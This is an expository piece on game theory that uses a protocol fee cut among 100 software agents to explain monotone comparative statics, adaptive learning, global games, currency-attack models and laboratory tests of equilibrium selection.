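Cutting the protocol's fee from 0.6 to 0.3 is certain to raise adoption because it leaves only one equilibrium. Even when several equilibria remain, a forecaster can sometimes predict the direction of a change if the agents' actions are strategic complements. This method, called monotone comparative statics, uses only the direction in which each agent's incentives move, so the forecaster doesn't need to know the exact response curve.

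### Why the lowest and highest equilibria rise

An agent's payoff has increasing differences if its gain from choosing a higher action over a lower one never shrinks when other agents raise their actions. In the protocol example, each additional adopter adds 1/99 to the gain from adopting. The same condition can apply to a parameter. Cutting the fee from 0.6 to 0.4 adds 0.2 to the gain from adopting, whatever the others do.

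In a supermodular game, an agent's gain from raising its own action never shrinks when other agents raise theirs. If an agent chooses several things, such as a bid and a budget, raising one must also never reduce the gain from raising another. *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) shows that many models of price competition, bank runs and technology adoption are supermodular. It also proves that if a parameter change raises every agent's incentive to take higher actions, the lowest and highest equilibria each rise or stay the same.

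The proof compares whole patterns of behaviour. One pattern is higher than another if at least one agent's action is higher and no agent's is lower. Some pairs cannot be ranked, such as "only A adopts" and "only B adopts". But any collection of patterns has a least upper bound, the pattern in which each agent takes its highest action from the collection.

Tarski's fixed-point theorem applies to any rule that converts patterns into patterns and preserves their ranking. Such a rule always leaves at least one pattern unchanged. The highest unchanged pattern is the least upper bound of all the patterns that the rule either raises or leaves alone. The argument then has four steps:

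1. Let B be the rule that replaces each agent's action with its highest best response to the others. Because of increasing differences, B gives a higher pattern, or the same one, when the others' actions or the parameter rise.
2. B never lowers an equilibrium, because each agent's action there is already a best response and B picks the highest one.
3. By Tarski's theorem, the least upper bound of all the patterns that B doesn't lower is itself an equilibrium. No equilibrium can be higher.
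4. When the parameter rises, B still doesn't lower any of those patterns, and there may now be others that it doesn't lower. Adding patterns to a collection cannot reduce its least upper bound, so the highest equilibrium cannot fall.

The same argument with lowest best responses covers the lowest equilibrium.

In the graded version of the protocol, the curve P(*m*) serves as B. At a fee of 0.6, the curve doesn't lower adoption if the share is between 0% and 0.25% or between 67% and 97.8%. Cutting the fee to 0.4 widens these ranges to 0–2.2% and 33–99.7%. The upper ends of the two ranges are the lowest and highest equilibria, so both equilibria rise by about 2 percentage points.

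Milgrom and Roberts show that the lowest and highest equilibria also bound what agents do under many other theories of behaviour, including correlated equilibrium and a broad class of learning processes. But they warn that these bounds can be too wide to help. With exact best responses, "none adopt" and "all adopt" are the lowest and highest equilibria at every fee between 0 and 1, so the bounds rule out no level of adoption.

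### Why adoption could still fall

The theorem predicts how the highest and lowest equilibria move, not which one the agents play, so it doesn't rule out a collapse from the upper equilibrium to the lower one. The middle equilibrium moves in the opposite direction, falling from 67% to 33%.

*Weak monotone comparative statics* (2023) describes this as a shift in the weak set order but not in the strong one. In the weak order, every old equilibrium has a new one at or above it, and every new equilibrium has an old one at or below it. The strong order also requires that, for any old equilibrium and any new one, the lower of the two was an equilibrium before the change and the higher is an equilibrium after it. The protocol does not meet this requirement because the old middle equilibrium is 67% and the new one is 33%, and 33% was not an equilibrium at the old fee.

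The direction of the response is predictable if the policy change is large enough. Echenique and Sabarwal (2003) give a condition under which every old equilibrium is below every new one, and an algorithm for finding the smallest change that meets it. In the graded protocol, starting from a fee of 0.6, any cut to below about 0.32 meets the condition. A cut to 0.4 is too small, so a forecaster can rule out a fall only by assuming something about how the agents adjust.

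### Learning that starts from the old equilibrium

That assumption comes from Echenique's *Comparative Statics by Adaptive Dynamics and The Correspondence Principle* (2000; journal version 2002). He showed that if agents are at an equilibrium when a parameter change raises their incentives, adaptive learning leads them to higher actions.

*Iterative Monotone Comparative Statics* (Balbus, Olszewski and colleagues, 2024) defines agents as "adaptive" if their next actions stay within bounds set by play over a fixed number of past periods. Their actions must be no lower than their lowest best responses to the lowest actions in that window, and no higher than their highest best responses to the highest actions in it. Different agents can follow different formulas. *Strategic complementarity in games* (Vives and Vravosinos, 2024) notes that the result covers fictitious play, in which agents respond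 to the others' average past behaviour, and gradient dynamics, in which they adjust their actions in whatever direction raises their payoffs.

The proof starts from the old equilibrium, where every agent is playing a best response. The change raises best responses, so the agents' next actions are at or above the old equilibrium. From then on, everything the agents remember is at or above the old equilibrium, so their best responses are too. Actions may rise and then partly fall back, but they never drop below their old equilibrium levels.

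If agents in the protocol respond to the share they last saw, adoption that starts at 0.25% rises to 1.8% and then to 2.2%, while adoption that starts at 97.8% rises to 99.7% in one round. Adoption therefore cannot collapse from 97.8% to 2.2% under this kind of learning. With no assumption about which equilibrium agents select, the effect could be anywhere between −95 and +99 percentage points. Ruling out a fall narrows the range to between about +2 and +99.

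The learning assumption supports a narrower forecast. For games with two actions, Neary (2026), in *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games*, finds the lowest and highest equilibria that agents can reach if they switch to best responses one at a time, in any order. Agents reach the lowest if at first only those that gain by lowering their actions move, and then, once none are left, only those that gain by raising them. Reversing the two stages leads to the highest. After a rise in incentives, no agent at the old equilibrium gains by lowering its action, so both procedures lead to the same equilibrium.

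That place is the nearest equilibrium at or above the old one, which Sabarwal (2025) calls the natural prediction in *Order nearest comparative statics of equilibria*. In the graded protocol, agents that learn step by step stay on their branch, so the effect is about +2 points wherever they start. A rise of 99 points would require something other than step-by-step learning, such as an announcement that changed all the agents' expectations at once. The range from +2 to +99 points is therefore the right forecast for someone who is confident about the direction but not about how the agents learn.

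Balbus and colleagues extend the approach to cases where some actions fall. In their example, two partners each choose an effort level, and the smaller contribution limits their joint output. Suppose both put in 0.5, producing output of 1, and the first partner then becomes 20% more productive. The first partner might cut effort to 0.42, leaving output at 1, or the second might increase effort to 0.6, raising output to 1.2. There are also new equilibria with output below 1, but adaptive learning from the old equilibrium cannot settle at any of them. Output therefore cannot fall in the long run, even though one partner's effort might.

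### Equilibria that move the wrong way

Echenique's other main result concerns equilibria like the protocol's middle one, which moves the wrong way when the fee changes. It develops an idea from Paul Samuelson's 1947 work, the correspondence principle, which links the direction in which an equilibrium moves to its stability. In the protocol, if *s* is the slope of the response curve at an equilibrium, a small increase in the fee changes adoption at that equilibrium at the rate

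−*s* / (1 − *s*).

The slope is below 1 at the stable equilibria, so the rate is negative and a lower fee means more adoption. At the unstable middle equilibrium, the slope is about 2.2 and the rate is positive, so cutting the fee by 0.01 lowers that equilibrium by about 1.8 points.

Echenique extended the principle from equations like this one to games with many agents and large parameter changes. Suppose a forecaster picks one equilibrium for each value of the parameter, and the chosen equilibrium changes continuously with the parameter. If the chosen equilibrium ever falls as incentives rise, the forecaster must be picking unstable equilibria. Agents are unlikely to stay at such equilibria, so the forecaster can usually discard a predicted fall.

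The condition about jumps matters because a forecast can pick a stable equilibrium at every fee and still move the wrong way. For example, a forecaster could pick the upper equilibrium for fees above 0.5 and the lower one for fees below it. Adoption would then collapse when the fee is cut below 0.5. The result about learning from the old equilibrium rules out this forecast. Echenique (2004), in *A weak correspondence principle for models with complementarities*, also proves a weaker version, in which only some of the forecasts that move the wrong way must rely on unstable equilibria.

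### Agents that overshoot or start somewhere else

Software agents can violate the learning assumption by overshooting. Suppose two pricing programs each have a best response of $8 plus a fifth of the other's price, so both charge $10 in equilibrium. If higher costs raise the $8 to $8.80, the equilibrium price rises to $11. Programs that move straight to their best responses charge $10.80, then $10.96, and approach $11 from below. Programs that move three times as far as their best responses require charge $12.40, then $9.04, which is less than the $10 they charged before costs rose. A learning algorithm can behave this way if its step size is too large.

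Overshooting could turn a 2-point rise in the protocol's adoption into a 99-point one. If the fee cut led 40% of agents to try the protocol at once, adoption would be above the middle equilibrium of 33%, and ordinary best responses would then take it to 99.7%.

Retraining breaks the assumption that learning starts from the old equilibrium. Suppose adoption is at 97.8% when the fee falls to 0.4, and on the same day the developers install a new model that at first adopts only 25% of the time. Adoption then falls to 18%, 10% and 5% before settling at 2.2%. It drops by more than 95 percentage points even though the fee is lower and every agent is responding correctly to the fee and to the other agents.

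Balbus and colleagues prove the more limited result that, from any given starting point, the long-run limits on adaptive learning are at least as high with stronger incentives as with weaker ones. If the same retrained agents had faced a fee of 0.6, adoption would have settled at 0.25%. The fee cut therefore raised adoption by 2 points compared with retraining alone, even though adoption fell sharply from the month before. This comparison holds only if the new model responds to other agents in the same way at both fees.

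Away from equilibrium, the order of updates can determine the outcome. In the version with exact best responses and a fee of 0.4, suppose a retrained population starts with 40 adopters. Each adopter sees 39 others adopting, which is too few, while each non-adopter sees 40, which is enough. If an adopter updates first, it leaves and all the other adopters follow, but if a non-adopter updates first, it joins and all the other non-adopters follow. Neary shows that a best response never widens the range of equilibria the agents can still reach, and here the first response narrows it from two to one.

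### When adjustment is costly

Agents may also respond slowly because changing their actions is costly. *Comparative statics with adjustment costs and the Le Chatelier principle* (Dekel, Quah and Sinander, 2024) studies one decision-maker who has chosen the best action under the old conditions. A parameter then makes higher actions more attractive, but any change of action has a cost. The paper shows that the decision-maker still has an optimal action at least as high as the old one if cancelling all the upward adjustments, or all the downward ones, never raises the cost. When there is only one action to adjust, this condition means that no adjustment has a lower cost than leaving the action unchanged.

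Comparing the short run with the long run requires assuming a little more, namely that making an adjustment smaller never raises its cost. The decision-maker's short-run response then lies between the old action and the long-run one. This is Samuelson's Le Chatelier principle, that responses are larger over longer periods. Earlier versions assumed that some actions were completely fixed in the short run and others completely free. Dekel and colleagues allow almost any pattern of costs, including a fixed cost for making any change. Their result also covers decision-makers who plan many periods ahead.

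The extra condition fails when changes can be made only in large steps. Suppose a company runs 10 agents, a price cut makes 13 the best number, and the company's loss is the square of its distance from 13. If at first it can add agents only in blocks of five, it can stay at 10 and lose 9, or go to 15 and lose 4. It goes to 15, then drops to 13 once it can add or remove single agents. The number of agents still changes in the predicted direction, but the short-run increase is larger than the long-run one.

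Suppose an agent that adopts the protocol must at first pay 0.1 to connect its systems, and weighs this against one period's gain. For non-adopters, cutting the fee to 0.4 then has the same effect as cutting it to 0.5 with no connection cost. From the lower equilibrium, adoption rises only to 0.7% at first, then reaches 2.2% once the connection cost is gone. An early measurement would therefore understate the eventual effect, even if adoption stays on the same branch.

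### When more use by one agent discourages another

The method can fail when actions are strategic substitutes. Suppose one large agent and two small ones each decide whether to use a shared server. The server is worth 0.5 to the large agent. It is worth 0.7 to each small agent if the large one stays away, but only 0.3 if the large one uses it and slows it down. At a fee of 0.6, the two small agents use the server and the large one doesn't. At a fee of 0.4, the large agent joins and both small ones leave. Cutting the fee therefore reduces the number of users from two to one, even though it makes the server more attractive to every agent. This happens even though there is only one equilibrium at each fee.

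With two players, relabelling the actions can make the method work. For the two airlines deciding whether to enter a market, we can treat "enter" as the higher action for the first and "stay out" as the higher action for the second. The second airline gains more from staying out when the first enters, so the relabelled game is supermodular and, as Vives and Vravosinos explain, all the results apply. A subsidy to the first airline alone raises its entry and lowers its rival's in both extreme equilibria. But a subsidy to both airlines pushes one towards its higher action and the other towards its lower one, so the theorem gives no prediction. Relabelling fails with three airlines that discourage one another from entering, because at least two must have the same labelling, and their entry decisions are still substitutes.

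*A Characterization of Strategic Complementarities* (Echenique, 2001) proves that, with some qualifications, every game with several equilibria has complementarities under some ordering of its actions. Echenique considers this a negative result because it means complementarity alone predicts very little. The forecaster therefore needs an ordering that they can justify in advance and that is relevant to the outcome of interest.

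Even with substitutes, we can predict the direction in which some outcomes will change. *An ordinal approach to the empirical analysis of games* (Lazzati, Quah and Shirai, 2023) develops a method that assumes only that the players are in equilibrium without randomising and that their best responses move in known directions. The method doesn't require a formula for payoffs or a rule for selecting among equilibria. In the paper's illustration, two firms decide whether to enter each of many markets. Each firm is more willing to enter when conditions favour it and less willing when its rival enters. Two factors, A and B, affect the second firm's profits.

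| Markets out of 12 | Neither enters | Only firm 1 | Only firm 2 | Both enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither factor favourable | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Factor A favourable | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Factor B favourable | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

If both firms enter a market under poor conditions, each finds entry worthwhile even against a rival. Better conditions can only make entry more attractive, so both must still enter. If the mix of unrecorded differences between markets stays the same, the share of markets with two entrants therefore cannot fall when conditions improve, and data showing a fall would refute the model.

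The full test considers how one market would behave in all three situations. Each situation has four possible outcomes, so there are 64 combinations. Lazzati and colleagues' revealed monotonicity axiom identifies which combinations are consistent with the assumed best responses. A computer then checks whether some mixture of the consistent combinations reproduces the observed shares, and for the data above, a mixture of seven does.

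A standard model, in which each factor adds a fixed amount to profit, cannot explain the same data. The number of markets with two entrants rises by two when factor A is favourable and by one when factor B is, so A would have to add more to profit than B. But the number with no entrants falls by one when A is favourable and by two when B is, so B would have to add more than A. A forecaster using the standard model would be adding the fixed-amount assumption, which the data contradict.

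The same reasoning gives a forecast for a policy that makes both factors favourable, a combination that doesn't appear in the data. Any market that has two entrants when only one factor is favourable must still have two under the policy, so both firms enter at least 4 in 12 markets. Any market that stays empty under the policy would also be empty under worse conditions, so at most 1 in 12 has no entrant. In markets with a single entrant, these assumptions don't determine which firm enters.

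## When does private information leave only one equilibrium?

If agents start from their old equilibrium and learn, adoption cannot fall after the fee cut, but it might rise by 2 points or by 99. The theory of global games gives a single forecast by changing what the agents know. So far, the fee has been common knowledge, meaning that every agent knows it exactly, knows that all the others know it, and so on. In a global game, each agent instead sees the payoffs with a small private error. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) showed that in games with two agents and two actions, only one equilibrium survives as the error shrinks towards zero.

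### Working inwards from the extremes

Suppose the 100 agents can only estimate the protocol's fee, perhaps because it includes running costs that are hard to measure. Each agent's reading is the true fee plus its own error, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05. Before the readings arrive, all fees are equally likely, including fees above 1 and fees below 0 (a subsidy). An agent loses by adopting at a fee above 1 even if everyone else adopts, and gains by adopting at a fee below 0 even if nobody else does. The argument for a single equilibrium starts from these extremes, but it works even when the true fee is far from both.

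A reading tells an agent something about the other agents as well as about the fee. An agent with a reading of 0.9 expects any other agent's reading to be near 0.9 too, with a standard deviation of about 0.07, because both readings contain errors. It is then possible to eliminate choices that no sensible agent would make:

1. An agent with a reading above 1 expects to lose by adopting whatever the others do, so it doesn't adopt.
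2. An agent with a reading of exactly 1 expects half the others to have readings above 1, and so not to adopt. The remaining half aren't enough to justify a fee of 1, so this agent doesn't adopt either. The same reasoning rules out adoption at every reading above 0.907. At that reading, an agent expects 90.7% of the others to have readings below 1, just enough to cover the fee.
3. All the agents can now work out that nobody with a reading above 0.907 will adopt. Repeating step 2 from this new limit lowers it to 0.837, then to 0.782, and after ten rounds to 0.587.
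4. The same steps work upwards from 0. Agents with readings below 0 adopt, then those with readings below 0.093, then 0.163, and after ten rounds 0.413.

In general, if no agent with a reading above *k* adopts, the next limit is the *x* that solves

*x* = Φ((*k* − *x*) / (0.05√2)),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. The right-hand side is the largest share of the others that an agent with reading *x* can expect to adopt. The limit keeps falling until *x* equals *k*, and at that point the right-hand side is Φ(0), or 0.5. The limit that rises from 0 converges to the same value. In the only equilibrium, each agent adopts if its reading is below 0.5 and doesn't adopt if it is above.

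In *Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2000) analyse a game with the same payoffs, written in terms of 1 − *c* instead of the fee. They show that the cutoff is the same for any number of agents and any size of error.

A simpler argument gives the same cutoff. An agent with a reading of exactly 0.5 doesn't know how its reading ranks among the 100, so the number of others with lower readings, who will adopt, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99. On average half of the others adopt, so the agent expects to gain 0.5 and pay 0.5, and is indifferent.

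Agents can therefore reach the equilibrium without working through the elimination. They only need to estimate the fee, treat every share of adopters as equally likely, and choose the better action. Morris and Shin call the belief that every share is equally likely Laplacian. This belief is wrong for an agent with a reading of 0.4, which should expect most of the others to adopt, but it still leads that agent to the right action.

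### The forecast for the fee cut

If the true fee is *c* and the readings have a standard deviation of σ, the average share of agents that adopt is Φ((0.5 − *c*)/σ).

| True fee | Adoption if σ = 0.05 | Adoption if σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.3% | almost 0% |
| 0.55 | 15.9% | 0.6% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.45 | 84.1% | 99.4% |
| 0.40 | 97.7% | almost 100% |

Cutting the fee from 0.6 to 0.4 therefore raises adoption by 95 percentage points or more. When errors are small, a cut changes adoption substantially only if the fee crosses 0.5. Cutting it from 0.8 to 0.6 would have almost no effect on adoption, although it would save each adopter the same amount.

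The cutoff itself moves smoothly when the payoffs change. If the protocol became 10% more useful, so that universal adoption was worth 1.1 to each agent instead of 1, the marginal agent would expect a benefit of 0.55, and the cutoff fee would rise to 0.55. A forecaster can work out this effect without knowing which equilibrium the agents were playing.

This conflicts with the forecast of a 2-point rise for agents that learn step by step from near-zero adoption, because those agents respond to the share they last saw. In the global game, agents respond only to their own readings and to what these imply about everyone else's, so past adoption has no effect, and reversing the fee cut would reverse the rise. The basic model leaves out the possibility that all the agents can see that nobody adopted last month, which would give them a shared reason to expect the same again.

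Private differences between agents do not guarantee a single equilibrium. In the graded version of the protocol, each agent also had a small private gain or loss from adopting, yet there were three equilibria at a fee of 0.4. All the agents knew the fee, and none could infer anything about the others' gains or losses from its own. In the global game, an agent with a reading of 0.95 can infer that some of the others probably have readings above 1 and won't adopt. The elimination depends on agents being able to make this kind of inference from their own readings.

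### Risk dominance

The cutoff is also the fee at which the risk-dominant equilibrium changes. In a coordination game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is best for an agent that has no idea what the others will do. Such an agent expects half the others to adopt, so "all adopt" is risk-dominant at fees below 0.5 and "none adopt" at fees above it. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced the concept. Carlsson and van Damme proved that in games with two agents and two actions, agents play the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors in their private information shrink toward zero.

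The risk-dominant equilibrium can be worse for every agent than the other equilibrium, which is then called payoff-dominant. In the protocol, this happens at fees between 0.5 and 1, where the theory predicts a coordination failure.

When agents have different payoffs, an agent's action in the risk-dominant equilibrium can differ from its best response to a uniform belief. Yildiz's *Global Games* gives a definition for two agents that covers this case. Each agent needs some minimum probability that the other will play its part before playing along is worthwhile. The equilibrium is risk-dominant if these two probabilities add up to less than 1. Suppose one agent faces a fee of 0.7 and the other a fee of 0.2. The first needs to be 70% sure that the other will adopt and the second 20% sure, so "both adopt" is risk-dominant. But the first agent wouldn't adopt if it thought the other equally likely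 to adopt or not.

Heinemann (2024), in *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, studied how people behave in asymmetric games where the global-game equilibrium differs from the best response to a uniform belief. The best response to a uniform belief predicted individual choices better. When agents face different costs, a forecaster may therefore do better with that rule than with the global-game equilibrium.

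Frankel, Morris and Pauzner extended the uniqueness result to games with strategic complements and any number of agents and actions. But in some of these games, the remaining equilibrium depends on the exact distribution of the errors, which a forecaster is unlikely to know.

### Attacks on a currency

The best-known application is *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1998). A central bank pegs its currency at a fixed exchange rate, and traders can attack the peg by selling the currency. In a simple version, the peg breaks if the share of traders who attack is at least θ, where a higher θ represents a stronger economy. Attacking costs each trader *t* and pays 1 if the peg breaks. If θ is between 0 and 1 and everyone knows its value, "all attack" and "none attack" are both equilibria.

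Only one equilibrium remains when each trader observes θ with a small private error. The marginal trader treats every share of attackers as equally likely, so the chance that at least a share θ attack, which is enough to break the peg, is 1 − θ. This trader is indifferent between attacking and not attacking when 1 − θ = *t*, where *t* is the cost of attacking divided by the gain from a successful attack. If the gain is 1 and attacking costs 0.3, the peg breaks whenever θ is below 0.7. A tax that raised the cost to 0.4 would lower the threshold to 0.6, so the peg would then survive for θ between 0.6 and 0.7. If the gain doubled while the cost stayed at 0.3, the threshold would rise to 0.85.

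A policy may work entirely by changing what agents expect of one another. Suppose the bank borrows extra reserves, so that breaking the peg takes another 10% of the traders. This also lowers the threshold from 0.7 to 0.6. At a θ of 0.65, an attack by everyone would still succeed, since it now takes 75% of traders instead of 65%. But the marginal trader is less confident that enough others will join, so almost nobody attacks. Morris and Shin make this point in *Global Games* and note that in the limit of small errors, the reserves never defeat an attack.

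These indirect effects can outweigh the direct ones. In another of Morris and Shin's examples, investors have lent to a project and can either renew their loans or withdraw and take collateral. More collateral pays them more if the project fails, but it also makes withdrawing more attractive, so the project fails more often. With Morris and Shin's numbers, raising the collateral from nothing to 20% of the amount owed cuts the value of the debt from 50% to about 22% of that amount.

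### How much public information is too much?

Agents usually have some information in common, such as a published estimate of the protocol's costs. An agent whose own reading is well above the public estimate has reason to think most other agents have lower readings. It therefore no longer treats every rank as equally likely, the assumption that fixed the cutoff at 0.5. If the public estimate is precise enough, all agents rely on it heavily, and several equilibria become possible again.

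The precision of an estimate is 1 divided by the variance of its error. For the currency model with normally distributed errors, Lukyanov and Yosifov (2026), in *Defense Feedback and Global-Game Selection*, give a condition that guarantees a single cutoff equilibrium when only the traders act:

public precision < √(2π × private precision).

If the private readings have a standard deviation of 0.05, their precision is 400, and the public precision must be below about 50. The public estimate must therefore have a standard deviation above 0.14, almost three times that of the private readings. More precise private readings relax this limit. If their standard deviation fell to 0.01, the standard deviation of the public estimate could be as low as 0.063.

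The protocol's payoffs are slightly different. Under Morris and Shin's exact condition for those payoffs, the limit is 0.12 when private readings have a standard deviation of 0.05. Agents that run the same model and read the same documents may make the same errors. Their readings would then be closer to public information than to private, and there may be more than one equilibrium even if every agent is uncertain about the fee.

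Public information also moves the cutoff when only one equilibrium remains. With a public estimate of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, agents adopt only if their best estimate of the fee, combining public and private information, is below 0.44. They are more cautious because they expect other agents' estimates to be somewhat higher than their own. With a public estimate of 0.4, the cutoff rises to 0.56.

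Angeletos and Werning show in *Crises and Prices* that the condition can also fail when the shared information comes from the agents themselves, for example through a market price that pools what they know.

### Laboratory tests with groups of 15

In *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004), Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels had students play a version of the currency game. The working paper, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), describes the design in detail. Groups of 15 made ten decisions in each of 16 rounds. For each decision, the computer drew a number *Y* between 10 and 90. Option A paid a safe amount, either 20 or 50. Option B paid *Y* if enough of the group chose it and nothing otherwise. The number of people needed fell as *Y* rose. In some sessions everyone saw *Y*, while in others each person saw a private reading within 10 points of it.

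In one version, B needed 9 people at a *Y* of 44 and 10 people just below that. At 44, a person who chooses B needs 8 of the other 14 to do the same. If the number of others who choose B is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 14, the chance that at least 8 do is 7 in 15. B is then worth 20.5 on average, slightly more than a safe payoff of 20. Just below 44, the chance of getting enough people is 6 in 15, and B is worth only 17.6. The theory therefore predicts that people will switch from A to B at 44.

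More than 90% of participants behaved as if they had a threshold, choosing A below it and B above it. Heinemann's *Speculative Attacks and the Theory of Global Games* reports estimates for each session, and the table gives their averages. The efficient threshold is the one under which people choose B whenever they would all gain by doing so. For public information, the global-game prediction is the limit as private errors shrink to zero.

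| Safe payoff | People needed at *Y* = 50 | Efficient threshold | Predicted, public | Observed, public | Predicted, private | Observed, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 20 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 32.4 | 29.7 |
| 20 | 8 | 20 | 44.0 | 37.6 | 41.8 | 41.8 |
| 50 | 5 | 50 | 60.0 | 52.8 | 61.0 | 55.3 |
| 50 | 8 | 50 | 64.0 | 53.2 | 66.0 | 57.0 |

The thresholds rose with the safe payoff and with the number of people needed, as the theory predicts. If people had chosen the efficient equilibrium, the number needed would not have affected the thresholds. The theory predicted the levels of the thresholds less accurately. With public information, every average threshold lay between the efficient threshold and the global-game prediction, so people took the risky option more often than predicted. With private information, the prediction was accurate for a safe payoff of 20 but too high for a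 safe payoff of 50.

Lowering the safe payoff from 50 to 20 makes the risky option relatively more attractive, much as a fee cut would. In public-information groups that needed 8 people at a *Y* of 50, the threshold fell from 53.2 to 37.6, while the theory predicted a fall from 64 to 44. For a *Y* of 50, the theory correctly predicts that the typical group goes from failure to success. For a *Y* of 60, it predicts the same switch, but the typical group was already succeeding before the change. A forecaster using the theory would therefore have predicted the direction of the change correctly but would have been wrong about some of the switches from failure to success.

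Whether information was public or private made little difference. In theory, public information allows several equilibria, so different groups need not settle on the same threshold. But with a safe payoff of 20 and 8 people needed at a *Y* of 50, the groups' thresholds ranged from 32 to 42 with public information and from 35 to 47 with private information, so public information did not make the outcome noticeably harder to predict. It did make coordination on the risky option slightly easier, lowering thresholds by 3.6 points on average after allowing for other differences between sessions.

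Earlier play had some effect on thresholds, although the theory predicts none. When the safe payoff was 20, thresholds were about 5 points lower in groups that had already played with a safe payoff of 50. People had added a smaller margin to the safe payoff when it was 50, and Heinemann and colleagues suggest that they carried this margin over. More practice did not bring people to the predicted equilibrium. In two private-information sessions of 40 rounds, the thresholds were 60.4 and 56.0, compared with a prediction of 66.0. Heinemann attributes this to everyone in the group earning more when thresholds stayed below the predicted one.

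### When better information has the opposite effect

Szkup and Trevino, in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, tested the theory with pairs of students who played together for 50 rounds. The computer drew a number θ from a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 50, and each player saw a private reading of it. The precision of the readings varied between pairs. The risky action cost 18 and paid θ if it succeeded. When θ was between 0 and 100, the action succeeded only if both players chose it.

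The efficient threshold is 18, and the risk-dominant one is 36, because a player who thinks the other has a 50% chance of taking the risk breaks even when θ is twice the cost. Players with very noisy readings should rely more on the average θ of 50, which favours taking the risk. The theory therefore predicts a low threshold when readings are noisy, rising towards 36 as they become more precise.

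| Standard deviation of error | Predicted threshold | Average observed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.7 | 36.2 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.4 |
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.4 |
| 0 | several equilibria | 21.1 |

The observed thresholds were lowest when readings were precise. With no error, more than 77% of participants used the efficient threshold of 18. Playing repeatedly with the same partner might have helped them coordinate, but Szkup and Trevino found similarly efficient behaviour with precise readings when participants changed partners every round.

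Participants in further sessions estimated how likely their partner was to take the risk. Those with precise readings were too optimistic about their partners, while those with noisy readings were too pessimistic. They seem to have treated uncertainty about θ as if it were uncertainty about the other player. In the theory, more precise readings reduce uncertainty about θ but increase uncertainty about the other player near the cutoff, because a player there is less able to guess whether the other's reading is higher or lower.

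The experiments support the direction of the global-game forecast more strongly than its exact threshold, but the effect of the fee cut in the protocol example depends on that threshold. Heinemann and colleagues found that people with public information made choices close to the best response for someone who thinks each other person has a two-thirds chance of taking the risk, though they arrived at this figure after seeing the data. An agent with that belief would adopt the protocol at any fee below 0.67. If all 100 agents behaved this way, nearly all would already have adopted at a fee of 0.6, and the cut to 0.4 would change almost nothing.

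## When do announcements and interventions bring several equilibria back?

In the global game, cutting the fee from 0.6 to 0.4 raises adoption by at least 95 percentage points because each agent relies mainly on its own private reading of the fee. But agents usually learn of a fee cut from a public announcement. If the operator posts the new fee and there are no other costs, every agent knows the fee exactly and knows that the others know it. Agents then no longer use private readings, and "all adopt" and "none adopt" are both equilibria again.

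### How precise can an announcement be?

Suppose instead that the fee includes running costs that are hard to measure, and the operator publishes an estimate *p* of the total. Each agent combines this estimate with its own reading and adopts if the result is below a cutoff *k*. Morris and Shin's analysis implies that the cutoff solves

*k* = Φ(*g*(*k* − *p*)),

where *g* is larger when the published estimate is more precise. The right-hand side is the share of the others that an agent exactly at the cutoff expects to adopt.

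The table gives the solutions when the published estimate is 0.4 and private readings have a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Standard deviation of published estimate | *g* | Equilibrium cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.56 |
| 0.10 | 3.7 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 16.3 | about 0, 0.38 and about 1 |

A moderately precise announcement makes the forecast more certain. When its standard deviation is 0.10, agents adopt at almost any estimated fee below 1, so almost all of them adopt if the true fee is 0.4. Once the standard deviation falls below about 0.095, a second equilibrium becomes possible, in which agents adopt only if they estimate a very low fee. In that equilibrium, almost nobody adopts at a fee of 0.4, because each agent expects the others not to adopt.

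There can still be a single equilibrium after an exact fee is posted, because the agents might be privately uncertain about something else that affects all their payoffs, such as how reliable the protocol will be. A forecaster therefore needs to ask what the agents remain unsure about after the announcement, and how much of that uncertainty they share.

### Agents that read the same text or run the same model

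These models describe agents in general, not language models, so applying them to copies of one language model is an inference. If identical copies always draw the same conclusion from the same documentation, and can work out that they do, then that conclusion is public information among them, just as a posted fee would be.

A shared bias, by contrast, moves the cutoff without adding equilibria. Suppose every copy unknowingly overestimates the fee by 0.1 and also makes its own small random error. The global-game argument still implies that agents adopt when their readings are below 0.5, so they adopt when the true fee is below 0.4. The random errors help select an equilibrium only if each agent allows that other copies may have reached different conclusions.

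Agents may also have private information about each other's choices. Kuhle and Grafenhofer (2019), in *Observing Actions in Bayesian Games*, find that agents can coordinate on several equilibria if this information is precise, but that only one equilibrium remains if it is imprecise. If an AI agent interacts with copies of itself and can predict their choices by considering what it would do, its information might be precise enough. Replacing a mixed population of models with a single model could then bring back several equilibria even without an announcement. This too is an inference, because the agents in the paper observe one another with errors and do not share a design.

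### When a policy reveals what the policymaker knows

Agents can also learn something about a policymaker from its intervention. *Signaling in a Global Game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006) adds this to the currency game. A central bank knows the strength of the economy, θ, and can raise traders' cost of attacking the peg before they decide whether to attack. Traders see the new cost and their own noisy readings of θ. If the bank keeps the peg, its payoff is θ minus the share of traders who attack, and raising the cost of attacking is also costly for the bank.

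Suppose attacking normally costs 0.3, a successful attack pays 1, and the bank pays 2(*t* − 0.3) to raise the cost of attacking to *t*. If the bank could not change the cost, there would be one equilibrium, in which the peg breaks whenever θ is below 0.7. There are many equilibria when the bank can intervene, and the table shows three of them for normally distributed private errors with a standard deviation of 0.05.

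| Increase that deters traders | Values of θ at which the bank intervenes | Peg breaks if θ is below |
|---|---|---|
| No increase deters them | none | 0.70 |
| To at least 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.46 | 0.40 |
| To at least 0.4 | 0.20 to 0.31 | 0.20 |

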